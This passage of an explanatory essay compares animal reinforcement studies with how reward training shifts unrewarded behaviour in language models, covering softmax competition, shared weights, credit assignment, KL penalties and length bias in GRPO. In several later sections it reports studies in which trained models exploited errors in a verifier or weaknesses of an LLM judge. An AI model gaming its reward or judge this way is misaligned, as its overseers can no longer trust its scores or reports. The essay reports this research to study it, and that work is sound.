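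Such a habit can produce a gradient too. Suppose a guess has a 25% chance of being repeated if the guess before it was repeated, and a 10% chance otherwise. If the person always repeats the rewarded guess, the next three guesses are repeated 25%, about 14% and about 12% of the time.

*Studies of the "spread of effect"* (Iwahara, 1955) lists experimental support for this explanation. Sheffield and Jenkins found a similar gradient after guesses that people had repeated by chance, with no reward. When Zirkle moved the words to new positions between runs, the gradient disappeared for repetitions to the same word but remained for repetitions at the same position in the list. Iwahara wrote that researchers generally accepted guessing sequences as a sufficient explanation. Hearst, writing much later, instead proposes that people generalise from one position in the list to the next. Hearst also says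 that the evidence supports a spread to wrong answers just after the right one, but not to those before it.

The guessing habit undermines Thorndike's claim that reward strengthens neighbouring connections, but the change in behaviour is still real. Saying "right" after the 7 makes a wrong 3 more likely because the person's guessing habits link the two numbers.

### Does reinforcement make behaviour less varied?

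In 1951 the psychologist Antonitis let rats earn food by poking their noses anywhere along a slot half a metre long. Although position did not affect whether they got food, the rats concentrated their pokes in a narrower part of the slot as training went on, and spread them out again when the food stopped. One plausible reason is that food always follows a poke at some particular place, so a rat that happens to start at the left end gets its first pellets there and tends to go back.

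Reinforcement can also make behaviour more varied if food depends on variety. Page and Neuringer (1985) had pigeons make eight pecks, each on either a left or a right key, which allowed 256 possible sequences. In the most demanding condition, a sequence earned food only if it differed from each of the previous 50. A bird choosing keys at random would succeed about 82% of the time, since (255/256)⁵⁰ is 0.82. The pigeons learned to vary their sequences almost as much as a random process would. Neuringer reviews this work in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* (2004).

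The control condition matters more for unrewarded behaviour. The pigeons received food just as often for completing eight pecks, but no longer had to vary them. Variability dropped, and easy sequences such as eight pecks on the same key tended to take over. Researchers usually measure this with the U-value:

U = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here n is the number of possible sequences and pᵢ is the share of trials on which the animal produces sequence i. With four possible sequences, U is 1 if the animal uses them equally often, about 0.42 if one sequence makes up 85% of trials and the others 5% each, and 0 if the animal always produces the same sequence.

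An earlier experiment by Schwartz had suggested that pigeons couldn't learn to vary. But Schwartz also required exactly four pecks on each key, and only 70 of the 256 possible sequences meet that condition. Random pecking would have earned no food on nearly three quarters of trials, even though the experiment was meant to reward variation.

Researchers still disagree about whether the birds learned variability itself. Neuringer thinks that animals can behave almost randomly and that reinforcement can make their behaviour more or less random. One argument for this comes from an experiment that forced rats to pause between presses. Rats that had to repeat left, left, right, right did badly once the pauses exceeded about six seconds, presumably because they lost their place. Rats that had to vary their presses still did well with pauses of 20 seconds, which would be surprising if they were keeping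 track of what they had done.

Nergaard and Holth prefer an explanation in which animals do not learn to be variable. In their account, a sequence that has just earned food becomes stronger, but repeating it soon earns nothing, so it weakens and others replace it. Variety results from many sequences strengthening and weakening in turn. To support this explanation, they cite an experiment in which animals had to complete four varied sequences for each reinforcer, and the first two were more varied than the last two. Reinforced behaviour usually meets the requirement more closely as food approaches, so variability did not behave like a typical operant here. Both accounts are consistent with the control condition, in which variety declines when food no longer depends on it.

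Reinforcement can also lead to repetition in one feature of a response and variation in others. In *Reinforcement of variations and repetitions along three independent response dimensions* (2002), Ross and Neuringer asked people to draw rectangles on a computer screen, and divided size, shape and location into 16 categories each. One group earned points for repeating the size while varying the shape and location, another for repeating only the location, and a third for repeating only the shape. Each group learned its combination, but most participants couldn't say why some rectangles earned points and others didn't.

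This is good evidence that people can learn to control the three features separately. But the points depended on all three, so the experiment doesn't show that a feature stays the same when points don't depend on it. Kong, McEwan and colleagues (2012), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Reinforcement on Behavioral Variability*, repeated the drawing task and again found that every feature varied more when points required it. A related thesis, *An Analysis of the Impact of Reinforcement on Response Variability*, also examined features that didn't have to vary. Shape and location varied more when the other features had to vary, but area showed no significant difference. According to the thesis, the features may not have been independent. For example, a rectangle that nearly fills the screen has little room to move, so a change in size can force a change in location.

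### Competition for the animal's time

An animal that spends more time pressing a lever has less time for everything else. Richard Herrnstein turned this into an equation, starting from the matching law, which holds that animals divide their responses among alternatives in proportion to the reinforcement each one brings. In an ordinary experiment with one lever, the alternatives are whatever else the animal does, such as grooming or exploring. *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* sets out the two assumptions. The target response and all other behaviour match their shares of reinforcement, and together they add up to a constant, k. If B₁ is the rate of the target response and Bₑ the rate of everything else:

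B₁ / (B₁ + Bₑ) = R₁ / (R₁ + Rₑ) and B₁ + Bₑ = k

so

B₁ = k R₁ / (R₁ + Rₑ)

R₁ is the rate of reinforcement for the target response, and Rₑ is the estimated rate from all other sources, in the same units. Suppose k is 100 responses a minute and other behaviour brings the equivalent of 20 reinforcers an hour.

| Food for the target response, per hour (R₁) | Target response, per minute (B₁) | Everything else (Bₑ) |
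|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 75 | 25 |
| 180 | 90 | 10 |

Other behaviour falls from 50 to 10 although it is as rewarding as before. Each extra pellet also has a smaller effect than the last, because there is less other behaviour left to displace. Under the same equation, the target response falls from 75 to 50 if food for it stays at 60 an hour and Rₑ rises from 20 to 60, perhaps because someone puts a running wheel in the cage.

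The equation describes rates of lever pressing and key pecking well, but this is weaker evidence about unrewarded behaviour, because researchers usually estimate Rₑ from the curve for the target response without measuring activities such as grooming. The predicted decline in other behaviour follows from the assumption that the total amount of behaviour is constant. The prediction also applies only to unrewarded behaviour as a whole, so one unrewarded activity could increase while the rest declined.

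The same reasoning offers an explanation of behavioural contrast, which G. S. Reynolds described in 1961. A pigeon pecks a key that is sometimes red and sometimes green, and pecks at either colour earn food at the same rate. The experimenter then stops the food for red. Pecking at red falls, as expected, but pecking at green increases, although nothing about the food for green has changed. Herrnstein accounted for this by adding part of the food for the other colour to the bottom of the equation:

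B₁ = k R₁ / (R₁ + mR₂ + Rₑ)

R₂ is the food given during red, and m, between 0 and 1, is how much that food affects behaviour during green. If k is 100, R₁ and R₂ are both 20, Rₑ is 10 and m is one half, the bird pecks at green 50 times a minute. When R₂ drops to zero, the pecking rate rises to about 67 a minute.

If learning about red spread to green because the two are alike, stopping the food for red should reduce pecking at green, which is the opposite of contrast. Something similar happens in other animals. Behaviorist Book Club's *Interactions in multiple schedules* summarises a 1978 experiment in which Spealman trained squirrel monkeys on two alternating schedules and then removed food from one. Responding on the unchanged schedule dropped briefly. Competition and resemblance may both affect behaviour in such experiments, and their relative influence may depend on the species and how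 long the change has lasted.

### Behaviour that comes with the food

In 1948 Skinner gave hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Nearly all of them developed an odd, repetitive habit, such as turning anticlockwise around the cage. Skinner attributed these habits to accidental reinforcement. He argued that a bird does more of whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food arrives again. He called the result "superstition".

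Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did second by second. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds. After enough training, the birds spent the time soon after food on what Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities: turning in circles, flapping their wings or walking along the wall, with each bird having its own habits. Later in the interval, they began a terminal response, which continued until the food arrived. In all four birds, this eventually became pecking at the wall around the feeder, although one bird kept its head in the feeder instead when food came at irregular intervals.

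The early sessions are the strongest evidence against Skinner's explanation. At first, three of the four birds most often put their heads into the feeder, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened this behaviour, but it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it, in one case between the seventh and eighth sessions. When Staddon and Simmelhag made the food depend on pecking a key, the overall pattern hardly changed. They suggest that the requirement may mainly determine where a pigeon pecks, since food at predictable times is enough to make it peck.

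The interim activities are even harder to attribute to accidental reinforcement because they end several seconds before the food. *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients* estimates that a reinforcer strengthened responses made in the preceding second in one strain of rat, and responses nearly four times as far back in another. If pigeons are similar, food has little effect on a circle the bird turned nine seconds earlier. Similarly, rats fed at intervals with water available drink far more than they need shortly after each pellet. Rick (2018) reviews the competing explanations. A dry mouth might explain the drinking, but not the wheel running that the same feeding schedules produce. Some theorists still believe that reinforcement maintains these activities despite the long gap before food.

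Food can also bring out behaviour that delays or prevents its delivery. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for commercial shows, reported in 1961 that raccoons taught to drop coins into a box began rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box without letting go. Pigs doing a similar job dropped their coins and rooted at them with their snouts. These habits grew stronger as training went on, although they delayed the food. In an even clearer case, which Staddon and Simmelhag cite from Williams and Williams, a key lit up shortly before food, and pecking it turned off the light and cancelled the food, but the pigeons kept pecking. Neither intended nor accidental reinforcement can explain this pecking, because it prevented the reward.

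Species also differ in which behaviours food can strengthen. In 1975 Sara Shettleworth gave golden hamsters food for one of several natural activities. Digging, rearing and scrabbling at the wall increased greatly. Face washing, scratching and scent marking increased much less, even though the hamsters could earn food for them on the same terms. Before any of these activities had been rewarded, hungry hamsters expecting food already tended to dig, rear and scrabble more, and to wash, scratch and scent mark less. Food may therefore increase rearing in a hamster trained to do something else, because the hamster has come to expect food in that place.

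### Which unreinforced behaviours should rise, and which should fall?

Suppose a hungry rat earns pellets by pressing the middle of seven levers, in a chamber that also has a running wheel and a water bottle. Together, the findings let us predict what would happen to each of its other behaviours.

| Behaviour | Expected change | What could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing nearby levers | Rises, less so with distance | Falls later if food is immediate and the rat learns which lever works |
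| Grooming and scratching | Falls | Little change if food is rare |
| Exploring and searching around the feeder | Rises before food, even if it delays the food | Depends on how the species finds food |
| Drinking or wheel running | Rises just after a pellet, falls before the next | Needs regular gaps in which food is unlikely |
| Variation in how the rat presses | Falls | Rises if the reward requires variety or the food stops |

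Pressing on nearby levers is the hardest change to predict, because resemblance to the rewarded lever favours more pressing and competition with the rewarded response favours less. The balance can shift during training. In Escobar Hernández's thesis, when food came without delay, some rats' presses on the useless levers rose, stayed level for some sessions, and then fell almost to zero. An experimenter who compared only the first and last sessions could miss the rise. Diaz and colleagues also programmed no delay, but their rats were still pressing the neighbouring levers at the end of 30 sessions, so the decline may be slow or may depend on earlier training.

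Under a simple version of Herrnstein's equation, a rat that gets more food for pressing should have less time for drinking, yet food at regular intervals can make it drink much more than usual. This extra drinking is compatible with the equation if it fills the time after a pellet, when pressing would be unlikely to produce another, and displaces grooming or rest. The equation would give the same total for other behaviour whether or not drinking displaced grooming or rest.

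## Why does rewarding one output change the probability of others?

A rat that spends more time pressing one lever has less time for grooming, and it may also press the neighbouring levers more. Similar effects occur in language models, and in simple enough cases their size can be calculated. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so raising one leaves less for the rest. Responses also depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one more likely can make others more likely too. Two further effects arise because the reward applies to the whole response and because some features of a response tend to accompany success.

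### Competition for a fixed total

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so none can rise unless others fall. A model computes a raw score for each option, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(hᵢ) / Σ e^(hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the logit of option i, and the sum is over all options. A real model does this one token at a time, but treating whole responses as the options keeps the arithmetic short.

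Suppose responses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and training raises C's logit by 1. C's term in the formula grows by a factor of e, from 0.20 to 0.54, which brings the total to 1.34. Dividing each term by the new total gives 0.37 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B each lose about a quarter of their probability, and the ratio between them is still 5 to 3. This kind of competition lowers the probability of every other response by the same proportion.

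Actual updates can move the other logits too. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, derived the change for a policy with a separate logit for each response:

Δhᵢ = α · (dᵢ − S · pᵢ)

For a sampled response, dᵢ is its score minus the baseline, and for any other response it is zero. S is the sum of these differences over the sample. With a group average as the baseline, S is zero. In the earlier example of eight responses, three right answers at 5/7 balance five wrong ones at −3/7. When S is zero, the logits of unsampled responses do not change, though their probabilities can still change slightly because the total used to normalise them changes.

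Without that balance, penalising one output can also lower the probability of others. Suppose A, B and C start at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the only sample is C, and its difference is −1 with α set to 1. C's logit falls by 0.9, while A's rises by 0.7 and B's by 0.2. The new probabilities are 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02, so B falls from 0.20 to 0.14 although the penalty was for C. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Penalising an unlikely response also moves probability away from other unlikely responses and concentrates it on the most likely one.

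Yu and colleagues deliberately changed the balance while training a 7-billion-parameter maths model. When they multiplied the positive differences by ten, S became positive, which lowers the logits of everything unsampled, and the variety of the model's output fell fastest. When they divided the positive differences by ten, variety increased and the model solved 92.8% of a set of competition problems within 16 attempts, compared with 90.3% under balanced training. But one of the repeated runs collapsed partway through, probably because a negative S can also raise the logits of wrong answers that already have high probability.

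### Shared weights

A language model computes the logits of all responses from the same weights, rather than storing a separate logit for each. An update that raises C's logit therefore also changes the logits of responses that depend on those weights in a similar way. Suppose B resembles C, and its logit rises by 0.5 when C's rises by 1, while A's stays the same. If A, B and C again start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, they end with 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, so B becomes more likely although it was never rewarded.

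The resemblance has to be strong enough to outweigh the competition. In this example, B's probability rises only if its logit rises by more than about 0.4. If the logit rises by 0.2, B's probability drops to 0.26, a smaller fall than competition alone would have caused. Someone who looked only at the probabilities would conclude that training had weakened B, even though the update had raised its logit.

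The size of the spread follows from the update rule. Rewarding response y to prompt x changes the weights by α(r − b)∇ log π(y | x). A small change in the weights alters the log-probability of another response, y′, by roughly the inner product of that change with the gradient of y′. (The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of matching entries.) Therefore:

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ α · (r − b) · ⟨∇ log π(y′ | x′), ∇ log π(y | x)⟩

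The response y′ needn't be in the sample, and x′ can be a different prompt. When y earns a high score, y′ becomes more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, and its probability doesn't change if they are at right angles.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (2, 1) for C, (1, 1) for B and (−1.4, −1.0) for A. Their inner products with C's gradient are 5, 3 and −3.8. If α(r − b) is 0.02, the log-probabilities change by 0.10, 0.06 and −0.076, which takes C from 0.20 to 0.22, B from 0.30 to 0.32 and A from 0.50 to 0.46. The formula already includes competition between outputs. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the gradients weighted by the probabilities always sum to zero, so one output can only gain probability if another loses it.

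In a balanced group, an unsampled response becomes more likely only if it resembles the right answers more than the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues point out that whatever it has in common with all the sampled responses cancels, because the differences sum to zero. For example, a response whose inner product is 3 with the right answers and 1 with the wrong ones becomes more likely, but its probability would not change if both inner products were 3.

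*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) examines the final step of a model's computation, which multiplies a vector representing the text so far by a matrix to get the logits. Rewarding a token in one context changes that matrix, which raises the token's logit in other contexts in proportion to the inner product of the two contexts' vectors. The average cosine similarity between vectors from different samples was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.61, this change raises the token's logit 61% as much in the second context as in the first. Rewarding "perhaps" in a maths solution would therefore make "perhaps" more likely in quite different text.

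That figure covers only one part of the update. Another part comes from changes to the model's earlier layers and, according to Tomihari, can distinguish better between contexts. Penalties spread the same way, so penalising wrong answers that contain "perhaps" pushes down the word's probability in other contexts.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the role of shared weights by removing them. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 weights on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers, so that they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the checking program accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer, which made giving that wrong answer an accidentally rewarded behaviour. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers constant and varied how many problems had the same one.

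Before training, the accepted wrong answer made up about 13% of the total probability of accepted answers on an average problem. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 16%, though individual runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%. Training on sampled groups of eight responses gave a clearer result, with a rise of 66 percentage points when the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem. Accepting an answer on one problem tends to raise its probability on the others, and rejecting it tends to lower it.

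Li and colleagues then gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems that shared an error now made almost no difference, which is strong evidence that the influence had passed between problems through the shared weights. The direction of the change was less reliable. With larger steps, even errors accepted for only one problem became more common, because of effects within each problem.

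### Credit for the whole response

Without a value network, training gives the decisive step of a solution the same credit as the filler around it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this for GRPO, a widely used method with a group-average baseline, when the only reward comes at the end.

Choices that receive the same credit can change in probability by different amounts. Suppose the model has two options at some point in the text and picks a hedge that had a 10% chance. If α(r − b) is 0.5 and the two logits can move separately, the hedge's probability rises to 21%. A word that already had a 99% chance stays at 99%. Reinforcement therefore has the most effect on choices that were still uncertain, such as whether to hedge or how to begin the next paragraph, even if those choices didn't affect the score.

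*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a case in which a model wrote a database query that selected the wrong column but was otherwise correct. The query earned several separate rewards, including one for its format, and together they outweighed the penalty for the wrong result. The training method credited the entire query, including the wrong column. The paper proposes running the response through the model with and without the information that each reward depends on, and giving most of the credit to the tokens whose predicted probabilities change.

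Credit for an irrelevant feature should cancel over many samples, but it may not within a single group. In the earlier example, three of the eight responses are right. Suppose that four of the eight contain a hedge that has no bearing on accuracy. If one of the hedged responses is right, the total credit for hedging is 5/7 − 3 × 3/7, or −4/7. If two are right, it is 2 × 5/7 − 2 × 3/7, or +4/7. No arrangement of the four hedges gives zero, so every group like this makes hedging either more or less likely. A short training run can end before these effects average out, leaving a change in hedging that is due only to chance.

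Larger groups reduce this noise, though perhaps less than expected. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths and found that the responses' contributions to the gradient lay mostly along about two directions in groups of two, four and eight responses. Responses to the same problem seem to share much of their structure, which makes it harder to separate a useful step from the habits that accompany it.

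### How much should a correlated feature increase?

If hedges do accompany right answers, the credit no longer cancels, and hedging should become more common. The objective with a KL penalty makes it possible to calculate by how much. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. For one prompt, choose the policy π that makes the average score minus the penalty as large as possible, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives:

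r(y) − β · (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that keeps the total at one. Solving for π gives the optimum:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Training to this optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Two responses with the same score therefore keep their original probability ratio, even if their styles differ. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that REINFORCE with a KL penalty also preserves these ratios if it converges. Li and colleagues describe the optimum as a filter because it changes the total probability of the accepted answers but not their relative probabilities.

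A feature's frequency can therefore change only if the feature is associated with the score. If it starts in a fraction f of answers, its new frequency is:

f* = f · E[e^(r/β) | feature] / E[e^(r/β)]

Both averages are over responses from the starting policy. Suppose 20% of the answers to a problem contain hedges, and 60% of hedged answers are right, compared with 40% of the others. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0. With β at 0.5, a right answer's weight is e², about 7.39, and a wrong answer's weight is 1. The average weight is 0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4 = 4.83 for hedged answers and 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 = 3.56 for the others. The new frequency of hedged answers is 0.2 × 4.83 / (0.2 × 4.83 + 0.8 × 3.56), or about 25%.

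| Strength of the penalty (β) | Answers that are right | Answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 20% |
| 1 | 68% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 25% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 27% |

Weakening the penalty further cannot raise the frequency of hedging above 27%, because that is the share of hedged answers among the correct answers before training. If hedged and unhedged answers were equally accurate, the frequency would stay at 20%. If their accuracies were swapped, it would drop to about 16% with β at 0.5.

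The size of a change gives a rough test of explanations for it. For hedging to go from 20% to 80% at the optimum, hedged answers would have to be at least 16 times as likely to be right as unhedged answers. A mild correlation with correctness can't fully explain a stylistic habit growing that much. Either the reward depends on the habit more strongly than anyone realised, or the training has ended far from the optimum.

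The calculation applies to each prompt separately. If a model hedges more on easy problems but its hedged and unhedged answers to any given problem are equally accurate, the optimum does not change how often it hedges on each problem. Counts combined across problems can hide this, because training usually increases the share of right answers that come from hard problems. A habit common on hard problems then appears in a larger share of all right answers, even if its rate on each problem stays constant. Li and colleagues calculated that pooling alone would raise the share of wrong answers among accepted ones by 5.7 percentage points in their multiplication task.

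The choice of prompts can also make reinforcement seem to favour one behaviour in general. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models that could reason in more than one style on mixtures of two kinds of problem. Afterwards, the proportion of answers in the forward style closely matched the proportion of problems that suited it, whether 50%, 75% or 90%. The models had learned which style to use for which problem, but someone who only counted styles could have concluded that reinforcement favours forward reasoning in general.

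### Why training departs from the optimum

The optimum describes training that takes every possible response into account, but a model learns only from the responses it samples. With a small β, the optimum gives nearly all the probability to a rewarded response that began at 0.5%. In Clay and colleagues' film quotation experiment, a model that started at about that rate reached only 10% after training. With partial credit for near misses, the same model reached nearly 50%.

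Repeated updates also favour whatever was already common. Without a KL penalty, and with separate logits, Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses, p₁/p₂, changes at a rate proportional to:

(p₁ − p₂) · (1 − V)

When two responses earn the same reward, the more common one gains probability relative to the other, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. This continues as long as some answers are still wrong. Suppose two right answers start at probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and a wrong one at 0.50, so the more common right answer makes up 60% of the right answers. If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, that share rises to about 69% by the time the model is right 90% of the time, and to 83% when it is right 99% of the time. At the optimum with a KL penalty, the share would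 still be 60%. Any quirk of style in the more common answer also becomes more frequent, even though right answers with the quirk earn the same reward as those without it.

Reward training doesn't always favour the style that was most common at first. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), a model had learned several styles of solution from different maths datasets. Initially, 62% of its solutions were in one style and 28% in another, but after a short period of training nearly all of them were in the second style. When the researchers doubled the amount of data in the more common style before reward training, that style became dominant instead, and the final accuracy was lower. Neither a style's frequency nor its accuracy was enough to predict the result in every case.

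Because its weights are shared, a network often can't adjust each response separately and so can't reach the optimum exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a weak penalty then becomes risky. Suppose the network can reach only two policies. One is right 95% of the time, gives varied answers, and has a KL divergence of 0.7 from the starting policy. The other is right 97% of the time but gives almost the same answer every time, and its divergence is 3. With β at 0.1, the varied policy scores 0.88 on the full objective and the repetitive one 0.67. With β at 0.005, they score 0.947 and 0.955, so training favours the repetitive policy, even though it gains only two points of accuracy and loses nearly all variety.

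### Features the model already represents

Sometimes two rules earn the same reward during training, so the reward can't determine which one the model learns. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, studied such cases in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In one task, each prompt included a film rating. A reward model gave high scores for positive text after a rating above six out of ten and for negative text after a lower one. The word "review" appeared before every high rating and never before a low one, so the model could earn the same reward by using either the word or the rating to decide what to write.

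The researchers then tested the model on prompts that separated the two cues. They also measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each cue from the model's internal activity before reward training. Across several pairs of cues, the model tended to rely on the one that was easier to detect. Counterexamples in the training data helped, but more were needed when the intended cue was hard to detect. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, the misleading cue had to appear without the intended one in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts, respectively, for the model to reliably ignore it.

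This is direct evidence that a model's starting representations influence what it learns from a reward. But the experiment tested only cues in the prompt, one pair at a time, and the researchers discarded runs in which the model failed to learn the basic task.

Later work on larger models is broadly consistent with it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. A short period of reward training on maths mainly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Boosting those features in the original model raised its accuracy to that of the trained model, including under strict marking that required the expected answer format. Most of the gain from this short training was therefore available through features the model already had.

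Researchers who track a fixed set of features can't tell whether training created new ones. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) therefore compared models' internal features before and after training. Reward training added and removed few features, while supervised fine-tuning added and removed many more. Neither of these later experiments compared equally useful features that differed in how easy they were to detect, so the work on GPT-2 is still the more direct test.

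### What a KL penalty limits

The KL penalty limits how much the policy changes in total on the training prompts, regardless of which behaviour changes. Raising the frequency of hedges from 20% to 25%, with everything else kept in proportion, adds about 0.007 to the KL divergence, and so does raising the frequency of insults from 1% to 2.4%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows formally that keeping the policy close to its starting point limits how much more often it can exploit errors in the reward, but guarantees a low rate only if the starting model rarely exploited them.

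The divergence penalty can be too small to stop a model from losing a behaviour altogether. If a model drops a style that made up 10% of its answers and keeps the others in proportion, the divergence is −log 0.9, or 0.105. With β at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.005, which half a percentage point of extra accuracy would offset. The penalty is this small because the divergence is an average over responses from the current policy, which no longer include the missing style. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) identifies the same weakness in training for image generators, where the penalty affects only images that the current policy still produces.

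Stronger penalties don't reliably prevent accidentally rewarded behaviour. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained versions of a Llama model with penalty weights from zero to 0.1, using another language model as the judge. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed that every version exploited the first judge's weaknesses to a similar degree.

A penalty can also preserve faults that training would otherwise remove. In the multiplication task, when each accepted error was specific to one problem, training without a penalty reduced the errors and reached 97.8% accuracy. With the penalty coefficient β set to 0.3, Li and colleagues found that wrong answers kept their original share of the total probability of accepted answers, and accuracy was only 82.1%. Whether a penalty reduces harmful side effects therefore depends partly on how good the starting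 policy is.

Some alternatives are also meant to influence the direction of the change. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalised large gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. They argue that reward models are more accurate for such policies. Their method outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments, and in maths training it kept the model from focusing too much on the format of its answers.

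The KL penalty covers only the training prompts, so it does not directly penalise a model trained on maths for changing its advice about sleep. How far the model moves from its starting point on the training prompts may still indicate how it changes on other prompts, since the same weights produce both sets of answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured this distance by averaging over responses from the starting model, whereas the penalty averages over responses from the model being trained. It then compared the distance with the loss of ability on other tasks. A curve based on distance accounted for 96% of the variation in that loss in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. Even without a KL penalty, models trained by reward moved less and forgot less than models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

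In the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would require the least movement. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reward training, which suggests that the distance matters more than the training method. The relation looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), where distance and lost performance had a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and some models that had moved further had forgotten less.

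## Which features of style and reasoning text change?

Limiting how far training moves a policy doesn't determine which behaviours change. Researchers have compared models' replies before and after training for length, variety, vocabulary and tone, and have also compared the reasoning that models write before an answer. These comparisons differ in what the training rewarded, and some of the changes began during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was given.

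### Length

According to *λ-GRPO* (2025), almost every current method of reward or preference training tends to make replies longer than the task needs. When a reward model supplies the score, the extra length is usually rewarded by accident, because reward models tend to favour longer answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Developers can try to correct this in the preference data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes training a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. The preferred and rejected responses were about equally long across the dataset, so length was a poor guide to which response was preferred.

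Replies can also grow when a program checks the answers. DeepSeek trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, on problems in maths, programming and logic. The model earned points for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its responses grew steadily longer, and its accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training probably rewarded some of this growth by accident, since longer working can catch more mistakes. Late in training, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Solutions that the old limit would have cut off could now earn the reward.

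Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the training algorithm may cause some of the growth by itself. DeepSeek used GRPO, which in its usual form multiplies each token's update by:

(r − b) / (s · L)

Here b is the average score of the group, s is the standard deviation of its scores, and L is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose three of eight answers are right. GRPO averages over all eight, so b is 3/8. Leaving out s, which is the same for the whole group, the multiplier for each token is:

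| Answer | 250 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right (r − b = 5/8) | +0.0025 | +0.0006 |
| Wrong (r − b = −3/8) | −0.0015 | −0.0004 |

The penalty per token for the long wrong answer is a quarter of that for the short one. The update therefore favours long answers among wrong ones and short answers among right ones.

If right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, these effects cancel, because three times 5/8 equals five times 3/8. The division affects length mainly when the model can adjust the lengths of right and wrong answers separately, for example by writing more when a solution is going badly. Wrong answers then get longer and right ones shorter, so average length tends to rise when most answers are wrong.

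Other work broadly agrees on the direction. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that training on hard problems lengthens responses until the model can solve most of those problems. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote more than one trained only on right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance, but larger in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates per response instead of per token.

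Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by removing both divisions from the formula, a version they call Dr. GRPO. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition maths, scoring only whether the answer was right. Under both methods, responses grew as scores rose. Once scores were improving more slowly, responses kept growing only under GRPO. On the tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers, with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the formula matters, but it doesn't isolate the division by length, because dividing by s also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, an effect that *What Broke & Why* (2026) also describes.

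The problem also occurs in code for PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't divide by length. Liu and colleagues examined five popular PPO libraries and found that all five divided by length anyway. However, the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include this division, so it is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth the division explains.

The division by length also complicates the classification. Length counts as unrewarded because the score r ignores it. But the update in effect divides each response's credit by its length, which works like an accidental reward for long wrong answers. Correcting the score wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the update rule. Correcting the update rule doesn't seem to change what the model learns about the task. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the value of right and wrong responses for training, and found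 the same performance trends with the corrected formula as with the original.

### Variety

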